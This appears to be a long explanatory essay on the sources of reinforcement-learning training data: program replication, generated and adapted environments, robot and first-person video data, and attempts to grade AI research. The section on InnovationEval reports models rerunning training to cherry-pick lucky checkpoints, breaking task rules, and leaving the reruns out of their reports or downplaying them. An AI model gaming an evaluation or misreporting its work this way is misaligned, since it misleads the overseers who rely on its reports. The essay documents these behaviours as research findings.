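*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, published in June 2025 by the founders of Mechanize (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), proposed building tasks from whole programs, which are larger jobs than bug fixes. In "replication training", a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Software can grade the result by giving both programs the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The paper suggested starting with command-line tools for obscure encryption methods and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

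Software is an attractive source of environments because, like web text, it already exists in large amounts for reasons unrelated to training. Rebuilding a big program also requires a model to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working for the equivalent of months, all of which the models of 2025 did poorly.

Barnett and colleagues estimated how much practice this would take. They assumed DeepSeek's R1 had trained on 600,000 mathematics problems of about five minutes each, or roughly six years of nonstop human work. R1's reinforcement learning would have needed 1,000 times more computing power to match the largest pretraining runs. With the same number of attempts per problem, that gives about 6,000 years of tasks, which they rounded up to 10,000. They compared this with the total human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game *GTA V*.

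The result depends heavily on the first figure. DeepSeek later disclosed only about 43,000 problems, some of them in programming. At five minutes each, these would take about five months, which multiplied by 1,000 is only about 400 years. That figure is probably too low, because programming problems take longer than five minutes, but it suggests that the original estimate was several times too high. If rebuilding a program takes a person a month, 10,000 years of practice would require 120,000 programs, and 400 years would require about 5,000.

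Barnett and colleagues' broader prediction, that developers would train models across thousands of varied environments, matches the research of 2026 well. Their particular method, rebuilding whole programs, is harder to judge because the public collections consist mostly of single code changes and companies don't disclose whether they train on such tasks. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that good tests would take a lot of engineering, and doubted that this kind of practice would teach management or open-ended planning.

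### More problems or more kinds of problem

A developer can enlarge a training set by adding more problems of the same kind or by adding new kinds. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that only adding new kinds teaches an agent to cope with unfamiliar settings. They count two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them, for example because its commands have different effects. By that definition, 45,320 code repositories are arguably one environment with 45,320 tasks, since the agent always reads files, edits them and runs tests.

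The clearest experiment on this, *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), used 400 environments that people wrote by hand. Each is a program that generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding a function from its derivative, and grades the answers. Grading is easier than solving because the program can run code, while the model has to reason without it. For the derivative problems, the program picks a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative so that it can try to recover the original.

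Each environment also adjusts its own difficulty. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list, and the level goes up once the model solves 90% of the problems at the current top level. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the difficulty low, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning, and when they fixed it high, most attempts were wasted. Adjusting the difficulty avoids both problems. After 400 steps of joint training, some environments had reached level 12 and others were still at level 0, so no single setting would have suited them all.

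Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of problem and tested them on 50 kinds that were not in their training. Results improved with each increase in the number of kinds, even though a single environment can produce unlimited problems. They then trained NVIDIA's small ProRL model, which had stopped improving on its original problems, on all 400 environments. Its average on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the original problems used over three times as much computing power and raised the average by 0.49 points.

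Zeng and colleagues first tried having leading language models write the environments. The models produced ambiguous instructions, generators that made invalid or repetitive problems, and graders that broke on unexpected answers. They also rarely found problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Zeng and colleagues therefore decided the manual work was worthwhile.

### A designer that learns with its pupil

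Less than a year later, *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write better environments. A single language model takes two roles. As designer, it writes a small game as a program, with a starting state, rules and a score, and adds a hint that must not reveal the answer. As learner, it plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. Part of the designer's reward is how much the hint raises the learner's average score. If the learner always wins, or fails even with the hint, the designer gains almost nothing. The rest of the reward favours games that the learner wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

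Liu and colleagues compared this method with several others, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and eight tests it had not trained on:

| Source of the training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| Designer trained along with the learner | 58.3 |
| RLVE's 400 handmade environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written in advance by OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
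| Same designer, but without training or a memory of its earlier games | 40.5 |

The last row shows that poor environments can be worse than none. The untrained designer's games were as varied as the trained designer's, so variety alone did not make them useful. The table may slightly overstate the trained designer's results, because Liu and colleagues chose the best point in each ablation run using the same eight tests.

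The variety in the designer's games came from passages it received for each new set, drawn from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Without them, it at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By Liu and colleagues' measure, 100 games written without the documents contained only about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had them. This loss of variety resembles model collapse in text, where human-written material is also the remedy.

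Practice on the generated games improved the learner's scores on tests the designer never saw, but mostly on those that required similar skills. Four of the eight tests are puzzles from a public collection that cover the same sorts of skill as the games, and the learner improved on these by an average of 13 points. On the other four, which cover contest mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, it improved by an average of 3 points.

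The same pattern appeared when the designer wrote simulated software tools, such as a database the learner had to search and update. The learner gained 13.9 points on the test whose tasks most resembled the generated ones, 5.7 on the next and 3.6 on the least similar. Liu and colleagues had told the designer to write the general type of task these tests use, though they did not show it any test questions.

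It is also unclear whether the designer needs to be trained. Agent World Model, an earlier system with a fixed generator, raised an 8-billion-parameter model to 45.0 on one of the tool-use tests, while Liu and colleagues' model of the same size scored 41.8. The two differ in training data and budget, so these scores don't show which design is better. In the game experiments, the advantage over RLVE was under two points for the two smaller models and over five for the largest, so a trained designer may need a capable model to start from.

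### Adapting what people have built

The cheapest way to make new environments may be to change existing ones slightly and keep their graders. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Google Cloud) does this by adding a layer of software around the original environment. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in a simulated house. If this is easy for the agent, the layer can hide the mug in a drawer before the agent starts, or shorten the descriptions of the room so that the agent has to look around. If it is hard, the layer can wash the mug in advance. An AI model reviews the agent's attempts, identifies its weaknesses, writes the changes, and tests them on new attempts.

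Huang and colleagues compared 300 adapted environments with 300 originals and 300 that another system had generated. The agent's parameters stayed fixed, and it learned by writing down lessons from its attempts and using them later. It solved 47.67% of a set of programming tasks without lessons, 50.37% with lessons from the generated environments, 52.13% with lessons from the originals and 54.79% with lessons from the adapted ones. In related tests, results from repeated runs of one method typically varied by more than two points, so these gaps are suggestive at best. They still count against the idea that generated tasks are as good as the same number of human-made ones.

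They also trained a small model by reinforcement learning, and it did better with the adapted environments than with the originals on three of four measures. On the fourth, household tasks of unfamiliar kinds, the score fell from 89.6 to 88.8.

The five systems rely on people to different degrees:

| System | What it starts from | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| RLVE, by Zeng and colleagues | 400 generators and graders written by hand | Nothing |
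| EnvHarness, by Huang and colleagues | Existing tasks and graders | Changes to the starting state and rules |
| daVinci-Env, by Fu and colleagues | Programs, bug descriptions and fixes | The machine, the test script and some tests |
| Envs-FORGE, by Wu and colleagues | 100 working tasks | New versions of all five parts |
| SPADE, by Liu and colleagues | 15,000 documents | The whole game, its grader and a hint |

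### Errors that the checks miss

A human-written fix gives a model that generates programming tasks something independent to check them against. When a model writes both the solution and the tests, passing the tests shows only that the two agree. Suppose a model writes a payroll task whose solution and tests both start overtime after 45 hours a week, when the correct threshold is 40. The solution passes, so the task enters the training set, and reinforcement learning then penalises every attempt that applies the correct rule. Training the task-writing model on the scores of the model being trained on its tasks may not expose the error either, since the task would look hard.

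Researchers have paid less attention to such problems than to whether an environment runs. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that methods for checking correctness are well established, but few studies examine how to measure variety, complexity or realism.

Some developers replace the program behind an environment, such as a terminal or web page, with a text world model, which is a language model that predicts how the program would respond. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one model plays the user, the agent and the environment. The system produced over 90,000 training records without any real software. They warn that records become less realistic as they become cheaper to produce. They also cite a study in which such models correctly predicted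 the next state of simple text games about 99% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 50-step task has a 61% chance of containing no errors (0.99^50).

Generators also tend to work in a single field. Huang and colleagues compared their method with separate systems for household tasks, websites and code, but had no generator to compare it with for office work. A test that fails before a fix and passes afterwards works for software, but nobody has an equivalent for a treatment plan or a marketing campaign. Under the difficulty view, machines would take over producing data only where people already had good data and graders, and so far this has mostly been true. Within those fields, tasks have also become cheaper, as expected under the effort view.

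### Experience that the model chooses for itself

An agent can also learn from an environment without a task or a grader. When the agent runs a command, the terminal returns output or an error message, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't train the agent to predict. Microsoft's *ECHO* adds this prediction as a second training objective. The agent then learns how the terminal behaves even from attempts that fail the task, which partly addresses Ord's complaint that a long attempt yields only a single pass or fail.

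The start-up Induction Labs went further and let a model decide what to explore. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (30 November 2026), the method reached up to five times more diverse states. The company then trained a world model of a terminal on this experience, without human-supervised data at that stage. The world model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentWorldBench, a terminal benchmark it had not trained on. The benchmark's name suggests that it measures how well a model predicts a terminal's responses. If so, a specialised model could win without being any better at finishing useful work. Terminal commands also have immediate and repeatable effects, so one company's comparison on one benchmark is weak evidence about less orderly settings.

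Another obstacle to self-chosen exploration is that agents often fail to use what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions inside three sets of environments. Agents came across the solutions but struggled to respond to them because they did not expect them. Such an agent can collect a lot of varied experience and still miss the most useful part, unless training also teaches it to recognise when a discovery matters.

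## Robots: a domain that began without a stock of data

Mathematics, programming and office software run on computers, which can save every action and its result. Folding a shirt leaves no such record, and people have had hardly any reason to record what their muscles do, though they have long had reasons to write down what they think. A video shows where the hands went, but not how hard the fingers pressed, when the cloth began to slip, or which motor commands would make a particular robot do the same.

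*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a training example in which the model receives the camera pictures and the robot's state at one moment and predicts the next movement, for instance as a set of joint angles. Unlike next-word examples, which anyone can cut from existing text, a robot example requires somebody to move a robot and save the pictures and joint angles together.

### A gap of 100,000 years

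In August 2025, the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. Llama 3's training text alone, about 12 trillion words, would take some 95,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had taken a little under a year to make. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

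The estimate treats an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels as equally informative, and nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours as a language model does. It also assumes that collection continues at the 2025 rate, but that rate did not hold. A year later, one start-up had trained on more than a million hours of film of people, or 114 years played nonstop. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, December 2026) reported that a single American customer of the video-analysis company TwelveLabs was asking it to process at least 7.3 million hours a year. At that rate, equal to 833 years of film every year, the wait would fall from 100,000 years to 120. But Goldberg was counting recordings of robots, and film of people is a poorer substitute.

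### Steering robots remotely

In teleoperation, a person uses controls to move a robot while a computer records the robot's camera images and joint movements. The recordings suit the robot perfectly because they were made on it. They are also expensive, since every hour of recording requires a robot and a trained operator, and some companies fill whole halls with robots and operators. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

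More recordings of the same job eventually stop helping. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a two-armed robot folded clothes successfully 34% of the time after training on 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% after 120 hours, and 82% after 160 hours. The remaining failures began in situations that only the robot got into. For example, an expert might never crumple a sleeve the way the robot does, so no recording would show how to fix it. Someone has to watch the robot work, take over when it goes wrong, and add the correction to the data.

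Companies can collect training data without a robot by giving people a handheld gripper with a camera on it. The Chinese company Xiaomi pretrained a model on over 100,000 hours of such recordings, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. The largest controlled study of robot demonstrations, AgiBot's *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), used up to 30,000 hours.

### Filming people at work

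Filming people doing what they would be doing anyway is cheaper still. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese sewing-machine operator who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour, about $1.40, for wearing a camera on her head. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, which is only about 17 hours each. The American robot maker Figure pays people to film their housework and had received 37.5 million clips by October. Developers of general AI buy such film too. Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to make it, has three frontier AI companies as customers, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026).

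Preparing the footage costs more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an industry expert's estimate of about 100 yuan an hour for filming and 500 to 700 for preparation. At those prices, filming and preparing a million hours would cost roughly $85 million to $115 million, about a tenth of what Anthropic had discussed spending on environments in a year.

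*Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what the preparation can involve. Their software finds 21 points on each hand in every frame. Their robots grip with two jaws, so the thumb tip stands in for one jaw and a point between the index and middle fingertips for the other. The distance between the two sets how wide the gripper opens. Because people work faster than robots, the motion has to be slowed by a factor of 1.7 to 4. The software then removes the human arms from the picture, fills in the background, and searches for a mounting position from which the robot could reach the same points. Finally, it draws the robot into the scene and discards clips with impossible or senseless movements.

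They ran about 1,940 hours of film through this process for 15 kinds of robot arm and got 18,561 hours of training data. The extra hours contain no new human activity, since each film appears in up to 15 versions. They then pretrained one model on robot data alone and another on equal parts robot data and converted film, with the same total number of frames. The mixture raised the success rate from 50.9% to 53.5% in a simulator with randomly varied conditions, and from 29.3% to 39.6% with objects that the model had not seen in training for that task. Pretraining on film alone gave 37.3% at best under the varied conditions, so film improved results when combined with robot data but could not replace it.

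Conversion cannot recover what the camera never captured, which O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, lists as joint torques, touch, and the motor limits of the particular robot. For this reason Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, concludes that robotics has found a way to produce training data but not a stock of it. Dyna Robotics, the start-up with a million hours of recordings, raised its processing speed from 14,000 to 440,000 hours a week. At the new speed, a million hours takes just over two weeks instead of 16 months.

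### Simulation and practice in use

A simulator can run many copies of a robot at once and, as in XLand, look up whether each one succeeded. This works well for flying and walking, but handling objects is harder to simulate because success depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape where surfaces meet. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Topicqueue describes the GAUGE test, which compared three leading simulators with measured movements in 14 families of task. None was accurate in all of them, and the largest errors came with sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids. Developers are nevertheless moving into finer work, such as aligning gears and connecting cables (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*).

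Robots in commercial use produce data as they work, so the data reflects real friction and takes no extra labour to collect. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has sorted over 100 million parcels and collected 200,000 hours (about 22 years) of recordings in four years. The company used the recordings to improve sorting and then to teach its robots to stack. But a general-purpose robot would have to exist before it could collect general-purpose data. In an argument that also makes a commercial case for his company's work, Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for one narrow job, then widening the range of tasks as they collect data.

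A robot that learns by practising also needs a way to grade its attempts. RynnValue is a model trained on over 7,000 hours of video to estimate how much time remains before a task is finished. Nobody has to label the video, because the time remaining can be read from the recording's timestamps. When a robot used these estimates to learn from its own attempts, its success rate rose from 52.5% to 72.5%.

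The size of the collections roughly follows how easily each kind of data can be gathered:

| Kind of data | Large collections |
|---|---|
| First-person video | Over 1 million hours at Dyna; 1 million at NVIDIA, which has released 100,000 |
| Robots in use | 200,000 hours at Ambi, nearly all of it parcels |
| Handheld grippers | Over 100,000 hours at Xiaomi |
| Robot demonstrations | 30,000 hours at AgiBot |

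Lightwheel, a data company, has also put 100,000 hours of first-person video online, as Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, reports.

### What more hours have bought

The cleanest measurement comes from AgiBot, which trained the same model design on 300 to 30,000 hours of robot demonstrations. It then tested each version on 100 tasks with real robots, in scenes and with objects excluded from training, without tuning the models for individual tasks. The success rate on its main robot rose from 17.1% to 44.1%. A second robot, which supplied less than 2% of the data, improved from 13.4% to 31.1%, so it must have benefited from the first robot's recordings.

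Success also tracked the number of hours devoted to each type of skill, with a correlation of 0.80. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for human video. With the total held at 2,000 or 4,000 hours, more footage of the 500 most common tasks gave better results on several overall measures than footage of a wider range of tasks. If skills mostly need their own hours, the total hours needed will grow with the number of skills.

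The AgiBot gain comes to 13.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. If each further tenfold increase added the same amount, 90% success would take about 75 million hours of data, or 8,600 years. This is less than a tenth of Goldberg's gap but far beyond what anyone can collect by teleoperation. The projection is weak because it rests on only two end points and because success rates often climb faster in the middle of their range.

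Human video has given similar curves over wider ranges of data. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of it to train robots with many-jointed hands. NVIDIA reports that each doubling of the hours, from 1,000 to 20,000, reduced the model's error on human video kept out of training by almost the same amount, and that the robots also did better at their tasks with more hours. Besides the video, the method needed matched demonstrations by people and robots.

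Dyna Robotics (2026) extended the range to a million hours for its model Dyna-2, with no robot data in pretraining. The company made four training sets with the same mix of data, each containing all the smaller ones. It trained a model on each set and adapted every model to 14 tasks, using at most 10 hours of robot data per task. According to gmagazine, the average scores were 20% for 1,000 hours, 28% for 10,000, 45% for 100,000 and 53% for a million. The score for turning a key in a lockbox was 0% up to 100,000 hours and 90% at a million. Dyna designed and scored these tests itself and has not released the model. In its announcement, it highlighted a rise from 20% to 80–90% in precision manufacturing, but topicqueue points out that this was a single task.

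Dyna-2's prediction error on robot recordings outside its training data fell in proportion to D^−0.0713, where D is the number of hours of video. Ten times as much video cuts the error by 15%, and halving it takes about 17,000 times as much. The lockbox result shows that a small drop in average error can make the difference between never succeeding and usually succeeding.

Fine work costs more. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

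log N = a + b / (P − c),

where P is the error that the task allows and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Suppose that c is zero, and that a robot needs 100 demonstrations to place a peg within 4 millimetres and 1,000 to place it within 2. It would then need 100,000 for 1 millimetre. These numbers are invented, but the steepness is a property of the formula. Buying demonstrations is a hopeless way to reach very high precision if it holds in factories, and developers would need better sensors or conventional control there.

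### Why a person can steer the same robot

The speed of this progress is good evidence for the effort view. In 2025 Goldberg did not expect anyone to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. Within a year, companies were training on hand movements estimated from video. The estimates are still imprecise, but they proved useful in large enough quantities. *UniWAM* (2026) compared training sets of 250 to 5,000 hours and found that a small amount of human video interfered with learning from robots, while a large amount helped, so a laboratory with a few hundred hours could reasonably have concluded that training on human video didn't work.

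Patel draws a different lesson from teleoperation. People need very little practice to steer today's robots through useful work, so he regards robotics as a problem of algorithms, not of hardware or data. The operator sees through the robot's cameras and moves its motors, often without any sense of touch. The body and sensors are therefore adequate for the tasks that operators can do, so whatever is missing must be in the software.

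That leaves open whether the software lacks a better way of learning or the experience operators have gained from handling objects since infancy. Dyna-2's million hours amount to about 170 years of waking life, nearly seven times a 25-year-old's, yet its average score after further training was only 53%. This favours the view that the software needs a better way of learning, although the model only watched, whereas a person spends those years feeling and moving things.

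Dyna's own comparisons show that the two explanations are closely linked. Models that learned to predict both the coming video and the coming action did better on all 39 robot tasks than models that learned only actions, regardless of the amount of data. Adding 50,000 hours of video with no action labels to 50,000 labelled hours cut the error on robot recordings by 65%. An action-only model could not have learned from the unlabelled video, so the change of method made that video useful.

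NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, comes closer to the quick learning that Patel finds missing. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, reports that the model trained on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In NVIDIA's own tests on 50 tasks new to the robot, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration, 71% after one and 95% after five, which together took less than three minutes to record. Long runs in a real factory may go worse. But if new tasks need only five demonstrations, the model doesn't have to reach 90% success without any, and the 75 million hours become unnecessary.

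Models built mainly for other work can now control robots. GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in a simulated test called RoboLab-120, more than several specialised robot models did, though it took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on 42 simulated two-armed tasks, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. Frontier companies buy film of physical work, so these scores may come partly from robot data as well as from transfer from text and images. NVIDIA combines a general model, which plans and checks, with the specialised robot model GR00T 2, which moves the arms. On three toy-assembly tasks, GR00T 2 succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts alone, and in 97 or 98 with the general model.

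## Research judgement and long projects: work without a quick check

Someone can see within seconds that a robot has dropped a peg, and a program can fail its tests within minutes, but AI research takes much longer to judge. A team that tries a new training method may need three months to find that it does nothing for small models, and another year to find that it helps large ones. Other researchers may dispute both results.

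The delay makes practice take more time and computing power, because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task. Making 64 attempts at a five-minute mathematics problem takes a little over five hours in total, while 64 attempts at a three-month research project take 16 years and yield only one comparison. Running the attempts in parallel cuts the wait to three months, but it saves no computing power, and the model can still learn from only four rounds a year.

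The final verdict may also be unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such verdicts would often learn what one committee happened to like.

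### The effective horizon

Cotra's biological anchors report treated this delay as a main input. Its "effective horizon length" is, in Epoch AI's summary, the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system makes it better or worse. In next-word prediction, a few words may be enough. In research, it could take a whole project. The horizon enters the estimate roughly as

training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples,

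where a second means as much experience as a person takes in during one second. If everything else stays the same, a horizon ten times longer needs ten times the computation.

Cotra's median estimates for a network comparable to the brain ran from about 10^31 operations with a short horizon to about 10^38 with a long one, a factor of ten million. If the computation a project could afford grew tenfold every three years, the long horizon would delay general AI by 21 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The delay would therefore probably be shorter than her growth rates implied.

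A long task does not always involve a long wait for feedback, though. A programmer on a two-week job can run the tests every few minutes. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts this horizon at around 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's usual tasks. The author had expected a factor of about 4. So models can already handle some very long projects if they can check their progress along the way.

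### Grading the plan

A supervisor can often find the flaws in a student's research plan in an hour, months before any results come in. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this kind of criticism into a training signal. They had a language model read 6,872 published machine-learning papers and extract from each a problem the researchers had faced and a rubric of ten things a good plan would need. One problem was to improve the instructions that tell a model how to use software tools. Its rubric requires, among other things, a rule for when to stop revising the instructions.

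The model in training then wrote plans of up to 750 words without seeing the rubric. A frozen copy of the same model had the rubric and scored each plan by the share of rubric items it satisfied. 25 experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, so developers can get usable rubrics from published papers without paying a specialist to write each one.

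The frozen copy became unreliable as a grader after about 120 training steps. The scores it gave kept rising, but those from a stronger model no longer rose with them. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have fooled the weaker grader, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. A developer training the world's strongest model could not check for this problem with a stronger one and would have to pay experts to do it.

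Even the strong judges agreed only weakly with the experts. A panel of three leading models scored 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, the panel agreed with the experts in about 65% of cases. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that an automated reviewer of finished papers "cannot be trusted in isolation".

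Nobody carried out the plans, so the study cannot show whether they would have worked. In a side experiment, plans from a small trained model satisfied 29.7% of the rubric items, while summaries of what the original researchers had done satisfied 24.1%. The summaries were vague, which explains part of the gap. But the grader still scored untried plans above descriptions of plans that had succeeded, which suggests that its scores depend on the write-up as much as the idea.

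### Cutting research into pieces that have a score

Another remedy is to keep only the parts of research that produce a number within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight such tasks, including choosing pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run, a separate AI programmer runs them, and the model interprets the results. The programmer is the same for every model tested. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one chip, and scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes.

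They recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that reaches a given score in half the expert's chip time has a multiplier of 2. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

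Developers could use tasks like these for training as well as testing. At $282 each, 64 attempts would cost about $18,000. That is more than seven times Mechanize's estimate for a programming task, but a large company could afford it.

Most research, unlike these tasks, doesn't come with a score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring method and the data behind it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models made their own tests to replace the missing score, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score badly. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts could see the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who couldn't.

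A model could also save time by predicting the result of an experiment without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

### Recording researchers at work

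The screen recordings that Forethought proposes could also capture research judgement that papers leave out. No one has published a measurement of how much such recordings help. AI companies may already have much of this material, because their researchers increasingly work through the companies' own models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, and the average researcher's daily output of tokens more than doubled from the previous peak.

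Such a log shows which experiment a researcher chose next, but not whether another would have been better. There may also be fewer human choices to record. Anthropic says people now make less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its work.

The company can also learn by adopting a model's ideas and seeing whether its next system improves. This is the most realistic feedback available, but it is slow, and when a training run combines fifty changes, the company can't tell which of them helped.

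### Can models do AI research yet?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers "not yet". It summarises InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper they had never seen. That recent paper introduced SDPO, a training method that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of chip time each, and told them to invent a better one without internet access.

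On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. At similar running times, and excluding gains that broke the task's rules, it achieved 15%. It also seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its own reruns out of its report. A company that used such reports as training data would have to check each one first.

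A shortage of ideas was only part of the problem. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate test. None of the three matched the original result.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even less structure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ambitious ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious within ten hours, and finished with more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes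 on one of the questions.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, training on short tasks with a visible score does little to teach a model to recognise that a project is failing and start again, so the results are what one would expect if coverage is the problem.

Evidence from scored tasks is more favourable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a trial in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. OpenAI has also used GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out the later training of a smaller model. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company said this saved its researchers several weeks.

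The models have mostly done this by combining known techniques. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Prime Intellect, which had agents compete to speed up the training of a small model, also found no fundamentally new method. But none of the human experts' submissions in TasteVal contained one either, so 40 hours of chip time may be too little for anyone to invent much. InnovationEval is demanding in a different way, because it compares models with an idea already known to have worked. Most researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time would probably not have found SDPO.

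These tests therefore support "not yet" for full automation, but they don't show how far the models lag behind an ordinary researcher. The models in the two harshest tests are also several months old. A more recent test, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), gives agents 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital reports that all five models tested on its 25 challenges fell below the target in November.

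### Why Forethought expects a delay

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from but little data that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may need separate data for most parts of a researcher's work. The TasteVal trend gives some hope that they won't. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that companies haven't yet trained for experimental judgement directly, which would mean that it improved as a by-product of other training.

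Davidson's essay is mainly about what happens after a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. He expects the systems to reach that point through their numbers, speed and knowledge, while still needing far more data than a person to learn something new. Two data problems then slow them down.

One is the human-quality ceiling, above which AI systems have to spend scarce computing power working out demonstrations better than any they have seen.

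The other is that AI systems' own discoveries make their training data obsolete, since humans won't have written much about a method the systems have just invented. Inventing a technique is also easier than understanding it deeply. Davidson notes that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. AI systems could therefore match human researchers, replace the methods they were trained on, and then fall behind again.

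He expects neither problem to stop progress. Better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. AI systems can write varied examples of a new technique, and human experts can still help in the early stages. He would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

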